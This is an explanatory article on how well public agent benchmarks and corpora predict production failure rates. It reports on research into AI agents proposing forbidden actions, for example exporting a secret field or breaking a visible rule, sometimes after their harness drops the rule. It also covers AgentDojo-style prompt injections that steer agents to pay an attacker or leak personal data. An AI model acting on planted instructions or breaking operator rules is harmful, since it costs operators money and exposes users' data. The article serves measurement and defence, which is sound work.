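# Do public benchmarks and corpora predict how often AI agents fail in production?

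## What is a risk ingredient, and how does it differ from a failure?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to write code, look things up and deal with customers, and now and then an agent does something nobody wanted: it deletes the wrong file, leaks a document or pays out money. Outsiders have trouble finding out how often this happens in ordinary use. The best evidence lies in private conversations, which AI companies usually cannot share, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

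Researchers search public material, such as test tasks, recorded test runs and tool code, for conditions that could lead an agent to fail, and count them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, called these conditions "risk ingredients" and warned that counts of them are not production rates. Readers can easily miss the warning because ingredient counts and failure rates both appear as percentages.

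### A support agent and its parts

Suppose a shop lets an agent answer its customers. The agent can look up an order, read the returns policy and issue a refund, but it must not issue a refund without staff approval.

The model in this agent only produces text, some of which requests a tool. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives (its context), offers the tools, carries out the model's requests and applies permissions. The shop can write its approval rule into the context, which works only if the model follows it, or build a check into the harness that blocks the refund tool until an approval is on file. Two shops with the same model can therefore have very different refund problems, which is why the AI developer Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together.

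A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method of grading. *τ-bench: A Benchmark for Tool-Agent-User Interaction in Real-World Domains* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that closely resembles the shop. τ-bench has 115 tasks in an imaginary retail shop and 50 at an imaginary airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. A run is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. When the run ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in.

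A public corpus is a released set of tasks, trajectories, or the configurations and code of agents and tools that outsiders can open. Production is the use of a system by real people for real work. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database could be correct. Real customers' requests may not have a single correct outcome, and a real shop has no stored answer to check each refund against.

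### Ingredients, failures and the units in which to count them

A risk ingredient is a condition that a given failure needs or that makes it more likely. For the refund agent, one ingredient is a refund tool with no approval check in its code. Another is a customer message containing an instruction to ignore the policy. A third is a conversation so long that the harness has dropped the approval rule from the context. The failure occurs when the agent pays a refund without approval. All of these ingredients can be present for months without an unapproved refund.

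Failure needs its own definition because a benchmark's grade may not supply the right one. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent in τ-bench can break the policy by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still count as successful, because the database ends up in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, since the correct response to some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, is to leave the database unchanged. A benchmark can also fail an agent for a good result. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. A shop that wants to count unapproved refunds has to check whether each refund was approved,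 because neither the final balance nor the benchmark's pass mark will show it.

Prevalence is the share of units in a defined population that have some property. The word has no meaning without a named unit and population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 shops run such agents. Each agent has ten tools, and one of them, the refund tool, lacks an approval check. In a month, the agents handle 1 million sessions, each of which is one customer's whole conversation. These sessions contain 4 million runs, one for each request. The harness makes the refund tool available only when a request concerns an order, which happens in 800,000 runs across 400,000 sessions. The agents issue 50 refunds without approval, each in a different session, at 20 of the shops.

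| Unit | Share with the unchecked refund tool | Share with an unapproved refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | 1% |
| Run | 20% | 0.00125% |
| Session | 40% | 0.005% |
| Organisation | 100% | 10% |

Every figure in the table describes the same month, so the headlines "all shops are exposed" and "one session in 20,000 goes wrong" would both be true of it.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in real data. It covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. It reports how often compaction occurred, meaning that the harness replaced the earlier conversation with a summary because the context was near the model's limit. Compaction is an ingredient for the refund failure if the approval rule is in the part that the harness summarises. It occurred in 9.7% of sessions. There were 1,519 compactions in 357,161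 steps, or 0.4%, where a step is one call to the model and the tool calls that follow from it. The rate also depends on the population, since compaction occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions.

### From an ingredient to a failure rate

Once the unit and the population are fixed, a standard identity of probability connects the two quantities. Write I for the presence of the ingredient and F for the failure:

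P(F) = P(I) × P(F | I) + P(not I) × P(F | not I)

For the refund agent, the unit is a session and the ingredient is an attack, meaning text in the customer's message intended to trick the agent into paying. P(F) is then the share of all sessions that end in an unapproved refund, and P(I) is the share that contain an attack. P(F | I), the conditional failure rate, is the share of attacked sessions that end in an unapproved refund. P(not I) is the share of sessions without an attack, and P(F | not I) is the share of those that still end in an unapproved refund, perhaps because the agent misread the policy. If the failure cannot happen without the ingredient, the last term is zero.

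An audit of public material usually yields only a version of P(I), the share of items in a corpus that contain the ingredient. That share may differ from the share in the shop's traffic. Recorded benchmark runs can also give a conditional failure rate under the conditions of the test, but a scan of tool code can't, because it contains no runs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of runs in a benchmark contain an attack and the agent fails in 25% of those. Attacks then cause failures in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of runs. In production, attacks occur in 0.01% of sessions. If the agent still fails in 25% of those, attacks cause failures in 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.0025% of sessions, or 25 in a million. The benchmark figure is 9,000 times as high, entirely because of the difference in P(I). Benchmark designers reasonably include many attacks to see how the agent copes with them, but the 90% is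 their choice and doesn't measure how many customers try to cheat a shop.

The example assumes that the 25% carries over unchanged, although real attackers may be more or less skilled than the people who wrote the benchmark's attacks, and the shop's harness may block what the test harness let through. It also leaves out the second half of the identity, which covers failures in sessions without an attack. If the agent pays without approval in 0.1% of those sessions, the benchmark's total rises only from 22.5% to 22.51%. The production total rises from 0.0025% to about 0.1025%, and attacks now account for roughly one bad refund in forty. Someone who knew only the benchmark would spend the shop's money on attack filters, even though most of the losses came from ordinary misreadings of the policy.

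When a failure needs several ingredients at once, the auditor has to record which ones occur together in each session, because separate counts do not show how often they overlap. If 30% of sessions contain text from strangers and 40% give the agent a permission it does not need, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 30%, and the share with at least one could be anything from 40% to 70%.

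### Ingredients that public material lacks

The error can also run in the opposite direction. Santos-Grueiro measured how much of the available context the accumulated material filled in released benchmark runs, at 1,672 moments in customer-service tasks and 324 in coding tasks. It never overflowed, and filled at most 4.4% of the context in customer service and 11.3% in coding. An auditor who treated these runs as representative of production would set P(I) at zero and conclude that an agent never loses its approval rule through lack of space. Yet the developers whom Zhu and colleagues followed ran into compaction in nearly one session in ten. The comparison is loose, because the two studies measured different things and 43 people writing software don't represent a shop's customers well. But it does show that an ingredient can be absent from a set of public runs and still be routine in somebody's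 daily work.

To use invented numbers again, if 10% of the shop's sessions undergo compaction, and in 1% of those the agent loses the rule and pays without approval, the failure occurs in 0.1% of all sessions. That is 40 times the rate from attacks in the earlier example, yet an estimate based on the benchmark would have been zero.

Faults in the service itself are another candidate. For *State of AI Engineering*, the monitoring company Datadog examined records from more than a thousand of its customers and found that 5% of language model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Many of these errors occurred because the customer had exceeded the model provider's traffic limit. Datadog acknowledges that its customers are not a random sample of companies, and a failed call need not cause a bad refund. But if a call fails just after the agent has paid and before it has recorded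 the payment, a restarted agent could pay twice. Yao and colleagues built the tools of τ-bench as deterministic functions, which return the same result for the same call on the same data, so its tasks do not include outages.

### When the count is zero

An auditor who finds no failures still has to say how high the true failure rate could be. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

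Suppose the refund agent completes each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks once without issuing an unapproved refund. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/115, or 2.6%. At a million sessions a month, that rate would mean 26,000 bad refunds. To lower the bound to the 0.0025% in the attack example, the shop would need 120,000 sessions in a row without a failure. Sheahan and Carroll worked at about this scale, with roughly 100,000 public conversations, and report that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it there is about one in ten.

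The rule is common in drug research. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with two questions about any report of zero harms: how thoroughly did the researchers look for them, and how many patients did they study, for how long? For agents, the thoroughness of the search depends on the grader. A program that compares databases but never checks for approval will report zero unapproved refunds, however many there were. The rule also assumes independent trials, and ten runs of each of the 115 tasks make 1,150 runs but cover only 115 situations. Finally, the bound applies only to the population that the trials came from, so clean benchmark runs limit the failure rate on that benchmark but not among the shop's customers.

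### Four things "predict" could mean

Whether public material predicts failures in production depends on what is being predicted. Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, A and B, and later learns how each performs with customers. The numbers are again invented.

| Failure | Agent | Benchmark | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without approval | A | 20% | 0.02% |
| Refund without approval | B | 10% | 0.01% |
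| Refund of the wrong amount | A | 5% | 0.5% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | B | 4% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts the absolute rate badly. Williams and colleagues score such forecasts by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast that is double the actual rate and one that is half of it both score 2×. The benchmark's error is 1,000× for unapproved refunds. For wrong amounts, it is 10× with agent A and about 7× with agent B.

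The benchmark also ranks the failures incorrectly by frequency. Unapproved refunds are more common than wrong amounts in the benchmark but less common in production. The benchmark is better at ranking the systems. A makes more unapproved refunds than B in both the benchmark and production, but their order for wrong amounts is reversed.

The direction of change is whether a given failure becomes more or less common in a single product over time, for example after the shop replaces A with B. The benchmark predicts the direction correctly for unapproved refunds but incorrectly for wrong amounts. In this table, predicting the direction and ranking the systems amount to the same comparison. In practice they can give different answers, because customers and their requests may change between the months before the switch and the months after it.

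A shop needs the absolute rate of bad refunds to decide how much money to set aside for them, but to choose an agent it only needs a ranking of systems on the failure that costs it money. Williams and colleagues consider accurate rates their most ambitious goal, since anyone who can forecast rates closely can also predict the direction of change.

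## What did the audit of four public agent corpora count, and what did its test for the failure find?

A long conversation can push the shop's approval rule out of the refund agent's context. Santos-Grueiro's *Ghost in the Context* studies this failure. It begins with the audit of public corpora, which is where the term "risk ingredients" comes from. It then measures how often two widely available harnesses lose a rule as the context fills up, and tests whether models break a rule that is no longer in the context.

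### How a harness loses a rule

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that maintains a software repository. Its operator has told it not to delete release files unless a certain verification has succeeded. As comments, log files and the agent's notes pile up, the harness has to select what to include in each call to the model, and it may cut, summarise or reorder old messages. It may leave the rule out of the context even though the complete record still contains it. The last request may be a harmless-looking instruction to finish the cleanup.

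The paper distinguishes three ways a rule can go wrong during assembly. In eviction, the harness drops the rule. In semantic weakening, the harness replaces it with a more permissive summary, such as advice to clean up files "when appropriate". In misbinding, the wording stays the same but applies to the wrong thing, as when "this repo" comes to mean a different repository than the operator meant. The evidence for misbinding is the weakest. The paper counts a summary that is stricter than the original rule separately, as a loss of usefulness, because it permits nothing that the operator forbade.

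This failure can happen without an attacker, though an outsider could cause it by sending the agent very long or repetitive material. The attacker in Santos-Grueiro's model can do no more than that. Prompt injection is a different failure, in which the model follows instructions that someone has planted in material the agent reads. The distinction matters here because the audit's largest count is of prompt injections.

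### Four corpora and their rows

Santos-Grueiro searched four released corpora for conditions that belong to the threat. The paper gives counts only, and the percentages below follow from them.

| Corpus | What one row is | Rows | Main signal | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Trajectory | 1,000 | 113 with modified tool descriptions | 11.3% |
| AgentDojo | Run | 36,679 | 33,119 attack conditions | 90.3% |
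| τ-bench | Trajectory | 1,980 | 456 policy challenges | 23.0% |
| τ²-bench | Task definition or simulated run | 13,388 | 2,406 policy challenges | 18.0% |

ATBench is a public dataset of agent trajectories. A harness normally places tool descriptions in the context as trusted text, so someone who alters a description can steer the model without sending it a user message. The agent called a modified tool in 65 trajectories. Santos-Grueiro regards ATBench as the most direct evidence in the audit that trusted text can become contaminated. But modifying a tool description is different from losing a rule, and calling a modified tool doesn't necessarily cause harm.

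Most of the rows come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. It gives an agent 97 tasks to carry out in them, such as paying a bill described in a file. It also defines goals for an attacker, such as getting as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account, and plants matching instructions in the material that the agent's tools return. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same environment produced 629 test cases in the first version. Nine in ten of the released runs include attacks because researchers chose to run the benchmark mostly that way.

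Those runs also repeat a much smaller number of situations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) draws on the same logs and identifies 949 pairs of a task and an attacker goal for one wording of the attack. If the other wordings used the same pairs, each pair appears about 35 times on average among the 33,119 attack runs. For two of the pairs, the agent never saw the planted text in any recorded run with that wording. The attack condition therefore describes how a run was set up, and the agent may never have seen the attack.

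τ-bench contributes 1,980 trajectories, an average of 12 for each of the 165 customer-service tasks that Yao and colleagues wrote. The shop's or airline's policy is visible in every one. A harness can only lose a rule that exists, so this ingredient has a prevalence of 100%, although a visible policy is also what an auditor would hope to find.

τ²-bench mixes two units in a single total. It has 2,556 task definitions with their policies, which are materials for a test, and 10,832 simulated runs. The 2,406 policy challenges come to 18% of all the rows. They would be 22% of the simulated runs if they were all runs, and 94% of the task definitions if they were all definitions.

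Santos-Grueiro does not pool the four corpora because they record different things. Together they have 53,047 rows, of which 36,094 (68%) carry the signal that the table lists for their corpus. AgentDojo supplies 92% of those flagged rows, so the 68% mostly reflects how researchers chose to run one benchmark. Averaging the four percentages instead gives 36%, but neither figure describes any population of agents.

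None of the corpora records the failure itself, so better weighting would not help. To detect that a harness lost a rule, an auditor needs records of which rules were in force, what the harness did with them and which ones reached the model before each action. To measure how often this happens in production, the auditor needs those records from real traffic. Santos-Grueiro found neither kind of record in the public material.

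### The direction of AgentDojo's security label

The audit also reports that 27,866 of the 36,678 AgentDojo runs with a security label (76%) have a "failing" one. Santos-Grueiro never defines "failing". AgentDojo's own label suggests that the attacks in these runs did not succeed, though many readers will assume that they did.

Each attacker goal in AgentDojo comes with a security function, a short program that Debenedetti and colleagues wrote to inspect the environment after the run and check whether the goal has been met. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes the flag in the published logs the same way, as true when the agent carried out the attacker's task. If a failing label means that this flag is false, then no attack succeeded in the 27,866 runs.

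The two measures are easy to confuse. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains a version of the benchmark in its library of tests. The documentation for that version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, defines "Security" as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but the same line adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite quantity.

Published attack success rates help to check the two readings of "failing". Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with one attack, which succeeded in 1% of cases against the least affected model and 48% against the most affected. In a separate comparison of attack wordings, the most effective single wording succeeded in 58% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o. If "failing" meant a successful attack, the audit's labels would imply a success rate of at least 73%, well above all these results. That minimum assumes that all 3,560 runs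 outside the attack conditions were labeled failing, which leaves 24,306 failing labels among the attack runs.

The opposite reading leaves 8,812 true flags. Under that reading, attacks succeeded in 16% to 27% of the attack runs, depending on how many of the true flags belong to runs without an attack. This range is well within the published rates, but the comparison doesn't prove the reading correct, because the logs also cover models released after the original paper. One of those models is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Inspect Evals lists its attack success rate as about 7%, taken from the benchmark's leaderboard, and results like that make a rate of 73% even less likely.

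AgentDojo's definition is therefore clear, while Santos-Grueiro's use of "failing" remains formally unsettled. Nobody should quote the 27,866 as a count of security failures.

Even when read correctly, the flag is sometimes wrong. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that one attacker goal counts as achieved if the agent just opens a fixed web address. This affected 29 of 2,940 runs, and a manual review found no security violation in any of them. The flag can also miss partial successes, because the function requires the agent to achieve the whole goal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, which the official check does not count as a success. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier tested an attacker goal that required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and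 email the user's personal information to the attacker. Its success rate was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two.

### How full the context was

A harness has no need to drop anything while there is room, and the released runs that Santos-Grueiro measured had plenty of it. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can take in only a limited number at a time. System instructions, tool descriptions and the latest request use up part of that limit, and the harness keeps some space free for the model's answer. It must also leave room for the rules in force. Messages, documents and tool results compete for whatever remains. The pressure ratio ρ (rho) compares the two:

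ρ = tokens of candidate data / tokens of budget left for data

As an invented example, suppose a model can take 100,000 tokens. Fixed text uses 25,000, the answer needs 10,000 and the rules need 5,000, which leaves 60,000 for data. A conversation with 30,000 tokens of data has a ρ of 0.5 and fits. One with 90,000 has a ρ of 1.5, so the harness has to remove or shorten at least a third of the data.

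The runs with Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building agents, covered 90 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom settings. The runs with OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, covered five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The median ρ was 0.008 in customer service and 0.054 in coding. Even at its maximum ρ of 0.044, the customer-service agent would have needed about 23 times as much data to reach a ρ of 1, and the coding agent, with a maximum of 0.113, about nine times as much.

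The audit found 2,406 policy challenges in τ²-bench, but none of the τ²-bench runs whose pressure Santos-Grueiro measured had an overfull context, the ingredient closest to the failure. The number of policy challenges doesn't indicate how common overfull contexts are.

### Rules under imposed pressure

Santos-Grueiro had to impose the pressure to see harnesses lose rules. He used the recorded histories to calculate, without calling a model, what each framework would have kept if ρ had been between 0.5 and 3. The rule was either in a protected part of the context, such as the system instructions, or in an early message of the ordinary history. The second placement was hypothetical, because the policies in the released runs were in the protected part.

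Both frameworks offer several methods for managing a long history. The table shows the share of moments at which the rule survived intact, for selected methods and pressures.

| Framework and method | Where the rule was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
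| AutoGen, head and tail | Ordinary history | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Ordinary history | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarising | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protected rules survived at every pressure in the test. When the rule was in ordinary history, OpenHands's rolling method dropped it once ρ reached 1, while the summarising method weakened it. Two other methods, one in each framework, impose no limit. They kept every rule, but only by exceeding the budget, which Santos-Grueiro doesn't count as safe.

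AutoGen lost rules well before the context was full. Its message buffer preserved the rule equally rarely at every pressure tested, as expected if the buffer keeps a set number of messages regardless of their length. A low ρ therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule in ordinary history survives. The experiment didn't test pressures as low as those that occurred naturally. Its lowest setting, 0.5, is more than four times the highest value in the released runs.

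The samples are also smaller than they look, because the 1,672 customer-service moments come from 90 tasks and the 324 coding moments from only five conversations. Token counts are partly estimated from the spaces between words. These limits matter for estimating how often real conversations reach a given pressure, but they have little effect on the conclusion that placement makes a difference, since the losses follow from fixed rules in the software.

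An operator can act on this result by moving rules into the protected part of the context. Calculating a failure rate from it would also require knowing how many applications keep rules in ordinary history, which Santos-Grueiro did not estimate. People who type a rule into the chat halfway through a job presumably put it in ordinary history, but Santos-Grueiro did not count them either.

It also matters what a harness does when it runs out of room. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro made the active rules compete for limited space in 48 cases. A harness that copied in as many rules as would fit called the model with an incomplete set in 25 of them. When the same harness first checked whether the whole set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of proceeding with rules missing. That left 25 jobs unfinished, which some operators might not accept.

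### What models did without the rule

When a rule is dropped, the harness has failed, but the model may still behave well. To test behaviour, Santos-Grueiro varied the surrounding material and kept the assembly method, tools, request and context budget fixed. Five models completed 90 rows, each recording one model's response to one situation. In all 90, the model had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action, and in 20 the rule was missing or damaged.

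No model proposed an unsafe action in any of the 90 rows. The models completed the task safely in 60, refused unnecessarily in 9 and gave a malformed or invalid reply in 21.

With no failures in 90 rows, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 3.3% by both the rule of three and its exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). But in 70 of those rows the rule forbidding the action was intact, so they provide no evidence about a model that has lost it. For the other 20 rows, the exact limit is 13.9%. This result is compatible with a model that takes a forbidden action one in every eight times it loses a rule.

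Even a limit of 13.9% is too low, because the rows share models and tasks and are therefore not independent. If the 20 rows came from all five models, and each model always behaved the same way, they would amount to five observations and the limit would be 45%. Malformed replies weaken the evidence further because they don't show whether the model would have obeyed. If five of the 20 were malformed, the remaining 15 would give a limit of 18%, before any allowance for shared models.

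The tool descriptions in all 90 rows also contained indirect hints of the rule, so the models had not lost every trace of it. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats the test as a limit on what the paper can claim about behaviour, not as proof that missing rules are harmless. A production agent with plainer tool descriptions might have no such hints.

An appendix contains some evidence on the other side. Santos-Grueiro compared 24 pairs of runs for each combination of task and request. One run in each pair kept the exact rule, and the other lost it because the harness cut off older text. The request was either neutral, asking the agent only to finish its job, or in conflict with the rule.

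| Task | Request | Violations with the rule visible | Violations with the rule absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | Neutral | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Cloud access control | Conflicting | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Document disclosure | Neutral | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Document disclosure | Conflicting | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

In one neutral document task, the rule was never to reveal a certain secret field. The model GLM 5.2 exported the document with the secret included when the rule was not in view, and chose the redacted export when it was.

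The neutral results are suggestive, but the evidence is limited. All four differing pairs in the document task differ in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the rule made no difference. The two runs in each pair also used different methods of assembly, so the absence of the rule may not be the only cause, and Santos-Grueiro declines to draw a causal conclusion. The neutral results also don't contradict the zero violations in the stricter test, because a model that broke the rule at the combined neutral rate of 5 in 48 would still have no violations in 20 rows about one time in nine.

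Models also broke rules that were in front of them. Two further sets of runs covered seven kinds of office and technical work at four context sizes. With the harness that cuts off older text, the published percentages convert into these counts of unsafe proposals:

| Models | Rule absent | Rule preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Three small open models | 14 of 60 (23%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Six commercial models | 42 of 120 (35%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |

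The commercial models proposed forbidden actions much more often when the rule was missing, but the small models did so slightly less often. The rule survived mainly at the largest context size, so the columns differ in context size as well as in whether the rule was present, and Santos-Grueiro warns against citing these runs as evidence that a missing rule causes unsafe behaviour. The runs do show that the second half of the identity, failure without the ingredient, can be far from zero, so a shop that protected its rule perfectly could still have an agent that ignores it.

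A guard can stop such an agent. Santos-Grueiro used a program that checked each proposed action against the rule before carrying it out, and no violation got past it. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the guard and the scoring used the same formal version of the rules. The guard would protect a shop only against violations that the shop can express in that form, such as a refund with no approval on file.

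### From the counts to an unapproved refund

To calculate how often a lost rule leads to an unapproved refund, the shop would need to multiply four rates: how often the rule is in ordinary history, how often the harness then loses it, how often the model then requests the refund, and how often the harness then pays it. Each rate after the first is measured only among the cases that met all the earlier conditions.

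The audit's figures of 90%, 23% and 18% don't measure any of these shares. In the released runs, the first share would be zero because their policies were protected. In the replay, it is 100% by design, and the loss that follows ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the framework, the method and the pressure. For the model's response, the stricter test found no unsafe proposals but could not rule out rates up to at least 14%. The harness makes the payment whenever it has no guard.

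Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the audit shows untrusted text, trusted rules and attempts to get around those rules occur in released agent data, which was reason enough to run the controlled experiments. The audit does not show that harnesses in production often drop trusted rules.

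## Why do shares in a benchmark differ from shares in real use?

AgentDojo's high share of attacks was a design choice. Designers of other benchmarks also pick tasks that are hard, hostile or easy to grade, so the mix has no fixed relation to what users ask for. Nobody selected the contents of public code repositories and tool directories as a test, but counting those contents doesn't measure how much people use each item.

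### Tasks that somebody chose

Statisticians call such a benchmark a purposive sample because someone chose each item for a particular property instead of drawing it at random from a population. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a good set of agent tasks as one in which a program can check each result, the tasks require structurally different sequences of tool calls, and they are hard enough to separate strong agents from weak ones but not so hard that every agent fails. These criteria are sensible for measuring ability, but they make the mix of tasks less like ordinary use. If half of a shop's customers ask where their parcel is, a benchmark author who wants variety will write that task once, and may drop it if every model passes. The paper's criteria also include reflecting common patterns of tool use, but a benchmark can include a common pattern without matching its share in real use.

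*LiveAgentBench* (2026) draws its 104 scenarios from cases that users posted publicly, which makes them closer to real use than invented tasks would be. But it excludes questions that a simple search could answer. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, notes that tests in interactive environments can cover only what the environment supports and what a grader can verify. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that benchmarks concentrate on mathematics and engineering, although other fields account for much of human employment and economic value.

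*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 safety benchmarks by the source of the danger. In 13, the source is hostile material in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with planted instructions, and in only 4 it is a user who asks for something harmful. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how common each danger is in real use.

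A benchmark's design can fix the shares exactly. InjecAgent, one of the 40, has 1,054 cases covering 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. Since 17 × 62 = 1,054, it apparently pairs every user tool with every attacker tool, which would make all the attacks equally common regardless of which ones real attackers prefer.

Benchmarks also distort shares by repeating tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, compared the tool descriptions in two benchmarks with those of real tools. In BFCL v4, 6,002 of 8,726 descriptions repeated an earlier one word for word, and in UltraTool 12,052 of 14,084 did. Among real tools, only 10 of 2,766 did. Afsar points out that a benchmark that reuses one tool in many tasks will necessarily have a high repetition rate. This is harmless for testing models, but an auditor who counted the rows with a risky tool would mostly be measuring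 how often the benchmark's builders had reused it.

### Samples picked by outcome

Medical researchers often unbalance their samples deliberately. In a case-control study, they recruit people with and without a disease, then compare how many in each group had some exposure, such as smoking. This saves effort when the disease is rare, because a random sample would contain few patients. The paper *Case-Control Studies* uses an imaginary population of 300,000 people, including 100,000 smokers. The last two columns below add an invented study that randomly recruits 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people from that population.

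| | Smokers in population | Non-smokers in population | Smokers in study | Non-smokers in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Healthy | 60,000 | 190,000 | 240 | 760 |
| Share who are ill | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

Half of the people in the study are ill, because the researchers recruited them that way. In the population, 16.7% are ill. The study also exaggerates how often smokers are ill. What it gets right is the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness among smokers divided by the odds among non-smokers:

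Population: (40,000 × 190,000) / (10,000 × 60,000) = 12.7

Study: (800 × 760) / (200 × 240) = 12.7

Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* that this match requires selection not to depend on exposure, so a healthy smoker must be as likely to enter the study as a healthy non-smoker. An odds ratio also differs from a ratio of risks. Smokers in this population are 8 times as likely to be ill as non-smokers, but the odds ratio is 12.7. The two ratios are close when the disease is rare.

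To recover the prevalence, the researchers need the sampling fractions, which are the shares of ill and healthy people who entered the study. Here the fractions are 1 in 50 and 1 in 250, so multiplying the ill participants by 50 and the healthy ones by 250 gives their numbers in the population. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* notes that in practice the fraction for the healthy group is generally unknown. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes a way to reweight the sample to a prevalence known from elsewhere, but this doesn't help an auditor who is trying to find the prevalence.

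When builders plant attacks in a benchmark, they select tasks by what the tasks contain, not by whether an agent fails them. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an agent fails when attacked, but not how often attacks occur in real use. A benchmark filtered for difficulty is closer to a case-control study, because its builders decide which tasks to keep partly by whether a model fails them. Suppose an agent fails on 50 of 1,000 real requests, and the builders discard 800 that it always handles. The failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, though the agent hasn't changed. A reader who knows that 800 requests were discarded can recover the original 5%.

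The odds ratio can also be biased. If a benchmark's builders keep only attacks that have already fooled a model but don't filter harmless tasks by whether a model failed on them, their selection depends jointly on whether a task contains an attack and whether a model failed. The benchmark will then exaggerate how much an attack raises the odds of failure.

### Listed, installed and run

An auditor of public code draws items from a sampling frame, which is the list or source that supplies them. If the frame is a list of repositories, an abandoned student exercise gets the same weight as a program with millions of users.

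More than 70% of studies that mine software repositories use data from GitHub, where developers store and share code, according to *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026). In *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2016) found that most projects there were personal and inactive. *PHANTOM* (2019) cites their findings that only 63.4% of the sampled repositories were related to software development, 67% of projects had a single contributor, and 25% of repositories were active for more than 100 days.

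Researchers usually respond by filtering the projects they sample. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* drew 10,000 projects from those that were active in 2026 and had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). This removes homework and dead projects, but each of the 10,000 still counts equally, whether it has a hundred users or a million.

Not every listing in a directory of agent tools is a separate, usable product. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application find and call the tools of a separate program, called a server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined four MCP directories and found several links to the same repository, links to deleted repositories and servers that offered no tools. It also found a set of servers made vulnerable on purpose for teaching, which a scanner that counts listings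 would count as dangerous products.

Many listed servers don't start. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers of one locally run type in the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs.

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and responded | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

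Some of the servers that failed might run for a more patient user, so Afsar calls the 48.8% a lower bound. A higher share started in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers (16 of 24). Afsar attributes the gap to curation, but with only 24 servers it could be chance.

An audit that needs working servers therefore describes a smaller population than the list it starts from. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers and measured 7,222 of them (34.2%). Of the servers the audit started, 84% came from one directory. The paper therefore limits its prevalence estimates to open-source servers that people can run locally.

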